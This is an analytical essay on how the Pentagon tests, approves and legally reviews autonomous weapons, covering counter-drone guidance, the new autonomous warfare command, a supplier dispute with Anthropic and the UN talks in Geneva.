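The Senate committee would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against a realistic enemy. The director's office reports to the defense secretary rather than to the programmes whose weapons it assesses. Under the 2023 directive, it already approves test plans for major weapons and sets standards for collecting data on them once they are in service.

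The office has been losing the capacity to do this. Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts there in May 2025, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request in 2026 would cut its funding by two-thirds. Congress may not have agreed to that request, and a smaller office could still do good work on a few weapons. But learned software needs more testing than older software, and needs retesting after updates. If a law gave the office more to examine while its budget fell by two-thirds, its reviews would probably be less thorough.

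The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects in a review published on 14 October 2026. The ten included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and helping commanders make decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials on six projects said they had identified risks in operational use. Officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

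The six are not necessarily a bad sign, since a team that has found risks may have looked harder than one that hasn't. The three who didn't know about monitoring are more worrying, because testing in service depends on it. Some projects were at an early stage, though, and ten are too few to support conclusions about all 300. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

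In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the group that helps teach its project teams about responsible AI, but by February 2026 it had filled three. The GAO expected no improvement and recommended that the Pentagon deal with the shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but had not carried out the recommendation by 22 October.

### Counting delay as a risk

In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Several facts support him. Jamming in Ukraine has made weapons that rely on a pilot's radio link much less dependable, and Horowitz expects American forces in the Pacific to fight without reliable communications. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. That figure includes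 drones flown by people, so it is better evidence for the value of drones than for that of autonomy.

Delay can also make the evidence worse. If the enemy changes its camouflage every three months and a weapon takes two years to approve, the weapon will have been tested against camouflage the enemy no longer uses. While officials wait for better evidence, soldiers keep using older weapons, or have none against a new threat.

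On 28 September 2026 Hegseth applied this thinking to weapons that defend against drones. His memo covers many systems that aren't autonomous weapons, such as hand-held jammers, and it doesn't change the rules for using any of them. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, summarises the other main instructions:

- When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials should give an interim, conditional or time-limited approval while they complete the longer-term paperwork.
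- If another service has already cleared a system, officials must use its results to speed up their own approval.
- Nobody may repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

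A corrected version followed on 5 November, mostly to change which lawyers handle the reviews. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

It is right in principle to treat delay as a risk. If a new gun would save one life a month at a base, three more months of trials would mean three more deaths. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the gun has a fault that would bring down a helicopter with ten people aboard, and that the trials would reveal it. Fielding the gun now would then cause one death on average, fewer than the three from waiting, so the base should have it now. If the base is beside a civil airport and the fault would instead bring down an airliner carrying 150, the average rises to 15 deaths, and the base should wait for the trials.

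But officials can only make this comparison if they write down both sides. The memo requires a signed explanation for a refusal, but apparently nothing similar for an approval. An official who expects to answer for every refusal, but only for the occasional approval that ends in disaster, will tend to approve too much. A better rule would have officials record the expected harm from fielding the weapon as well as from waiting.

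The ban on repeated reviews saves effort when two bases are alike, but it is dangerous if officials treat a desert base and one near an airport as the same use, because a test record from the desert includes almost no airliners. Interim approvals are easier to defend. They resemble the staged release that Porter and colleagues recommend, provided that early users collect data and somebody withdraws the approval if the results are bad. If officials keep renewing an interim approval automatically, it in effect becomes a permanent approval based on weaker evidence.

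### Exercises and combat as evidence

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots for all the armed services. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the team setting it up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they aim to send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October.

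In a letter of 19 October quoted by MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, West and Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand and which to cut. They promised that no system would be "declared ready on paper".

This has advantages over a review based on documents. Ordinary troops would use the weapons early, as Ding recommends, and could report a confusing display while it is still easy to change. Exercises also expose weapons to mud, jamming and tired operators. If the organisers record what each munition would have attacked, including friendly vehicles, they could collect thousands of useful trials.

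Competitions can mislead, however, when many weapons each get only a few attempts. Imagine 20 competing drones that all hit their targets 70% of the time. If each makes ten attempts, there is a 96% chance that at least one will hit nine or ten times. The organisers might conclude that they had found a drone with a hit rate of 90%, when it was no better than the others. They could avoid this by testing the winner again and using only the new results to estimate its hit rate.

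Hit rates also reveal little about wrongful engagements, and a competition that awards points for destroying targets could favour the drones that attack most readily. Combat provides larger samples, but the records are worse, especially of what jammed drones hit when they miss their targets. If combat performance is measured by confirmed hits, a weapon that also attacks the wrong vehicles may look successful.

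The Senate's draft would create its own version of this command. It would have its own budget and the authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The armed services already run such tests on their own weapons, so this authority is not unusual. But the new command's purpose would be to get autonomous weapons into use quickly, and managers' estimates of risk can drift far from their engineers', as they did at NASA. The weaker the independent test office becomes, the more the Pentagon would depend on the command's assessment of its own weapons.

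### When the supplier says no

The company that makes the software may also refuse to accept a risk. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require its AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, rejected changes to its contract that would have removed safeguards against using the models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Liang writes that the Pentagon responded in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

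The weapons part of the dispute can be understood as a disagreement over who judges whether a model is reliable enough to attack without human control. A supplier whose contract prohibits such attacks makes that judgment in advance for every weapon, whereas a contract allowing "any lawful use" leaves the Pentagon to judge each weapon separately.

Each position has some merit. The developer has usually tested its model more than anyone else and knows where it fails. It also has little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product. But it doesn't know how a particular weapon would use the model, what limits the weapon would have, or how many soldiers would die without it, and voters don't choose the developer. The Pentagon answers to elected leaders, and its commanders are responsible for the attack. But it also wants the weapon and is cutting the staff who would test it.

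The law also sets no maximum error rate, so a use can be lawful even if a more careful buyer would reject it as unreliable. If the Pentagon wants suppliers to leave the judgment to its officials, it would help to show the suppliers, or an independent tester, the evidence those officials use.

In his June memorandum, Trump sided with the government. Under the memorandum, no company may be able to block, disable or weaken an AI system that troops depend on, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The stated reason is the safety of the troops, and a supplier that could switch off a weapon during a battle would endanger them. The memorandum also bars suppliers from making material changes without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help testers, because an unannounced update would leave them with test results for software that is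 no longer in the weapon.

The dispute may not affect the munition much, because its recogniser is a narrow program rather than a language model and would probably come from another company. Safeguards against fully autonomous weapons also wouldn't stop troops from using a language model to suggest targets that a person then approves. NOTUS notes that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign in Iran. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover such uses either, because it applies only to weapons.

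### What the lawyers need from the testers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires the many states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews of its own weapons. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, lawyers do a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

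A lawyer reviewing a rifle or a shell can rely on fairly stable facts about its accuracy and effects. An autonomous weapon is harder to review. The laws of war prohibit weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, so the lawyer has to know how often the weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank, and in what conditions. If the testers have flown it only over open farmland, the lawyer has no basis for approving its use over a town. A careful legal approval would therefore be limited to the operating conditions in the test report, and would lapse when engineers retrain the software or the army moves the weapon somewhere new.

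The law sets no maximum error rate. A lawyer can conclude that a weapon that errs in half its attacks is illegal and that one that errs once in a million is not, but cases in between require a judgment about risk as well as law. Two lawyers could reach different conclusions from the same test results. Outsiders can rarely compare states' legal reviews, because states don't have to publish them.

Lawyers also need enough time to review a weapon. The counter-drone memo gives them ten days from when they have the information they need. That may be enough for a gun of a type they already know, but it would be short for a weapon with a new learned recogniser. Under the Coons and Reed bill, the research under secretary could waive an updated legal review for more than a year if troops needed the system in a real conflict or the national interest was compelling, which is also when the weapon is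 most likely to meet something its testers never tried.

Britain has joined the protocol and has a policy about as flexible as the American one. In 2022 its government said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement", which could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. A British commander could therefore let a weapon select its own targets without breaking that policy, as long as the limits suited the situation. Like the American policy, the British one doesn't specify how well a supervisor has to perform, or how low the error rate has to be before limits alone are enough.

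### The talks in Geneva

More than a decade of international talks has not produced a common standard. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules for autonomous weapons before the treaty's members met in November 2026, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The experts had not settled whether the rules should be legally binding.

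The five-day conference ended early on 21 November without settling that either. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument over the next two years. The convention works by consensus, which gives countries that are building these weapons a lot of influence over what it says about them.

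People involved in the talks disagreed about the result. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible because the experts could recommend one. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that only a month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down".

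The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. The ban on weapons that target people would be easier to apply, because officials could often tell from a weapon's purpose whether it was covered. To apply the ban on unpredictable weapons, states would have to agree on what evidence shows that a weapon is predictable, and they would face the same difficulties as testers. States would also have trouble checking one another's compliance, because a munition that waits for human approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update.
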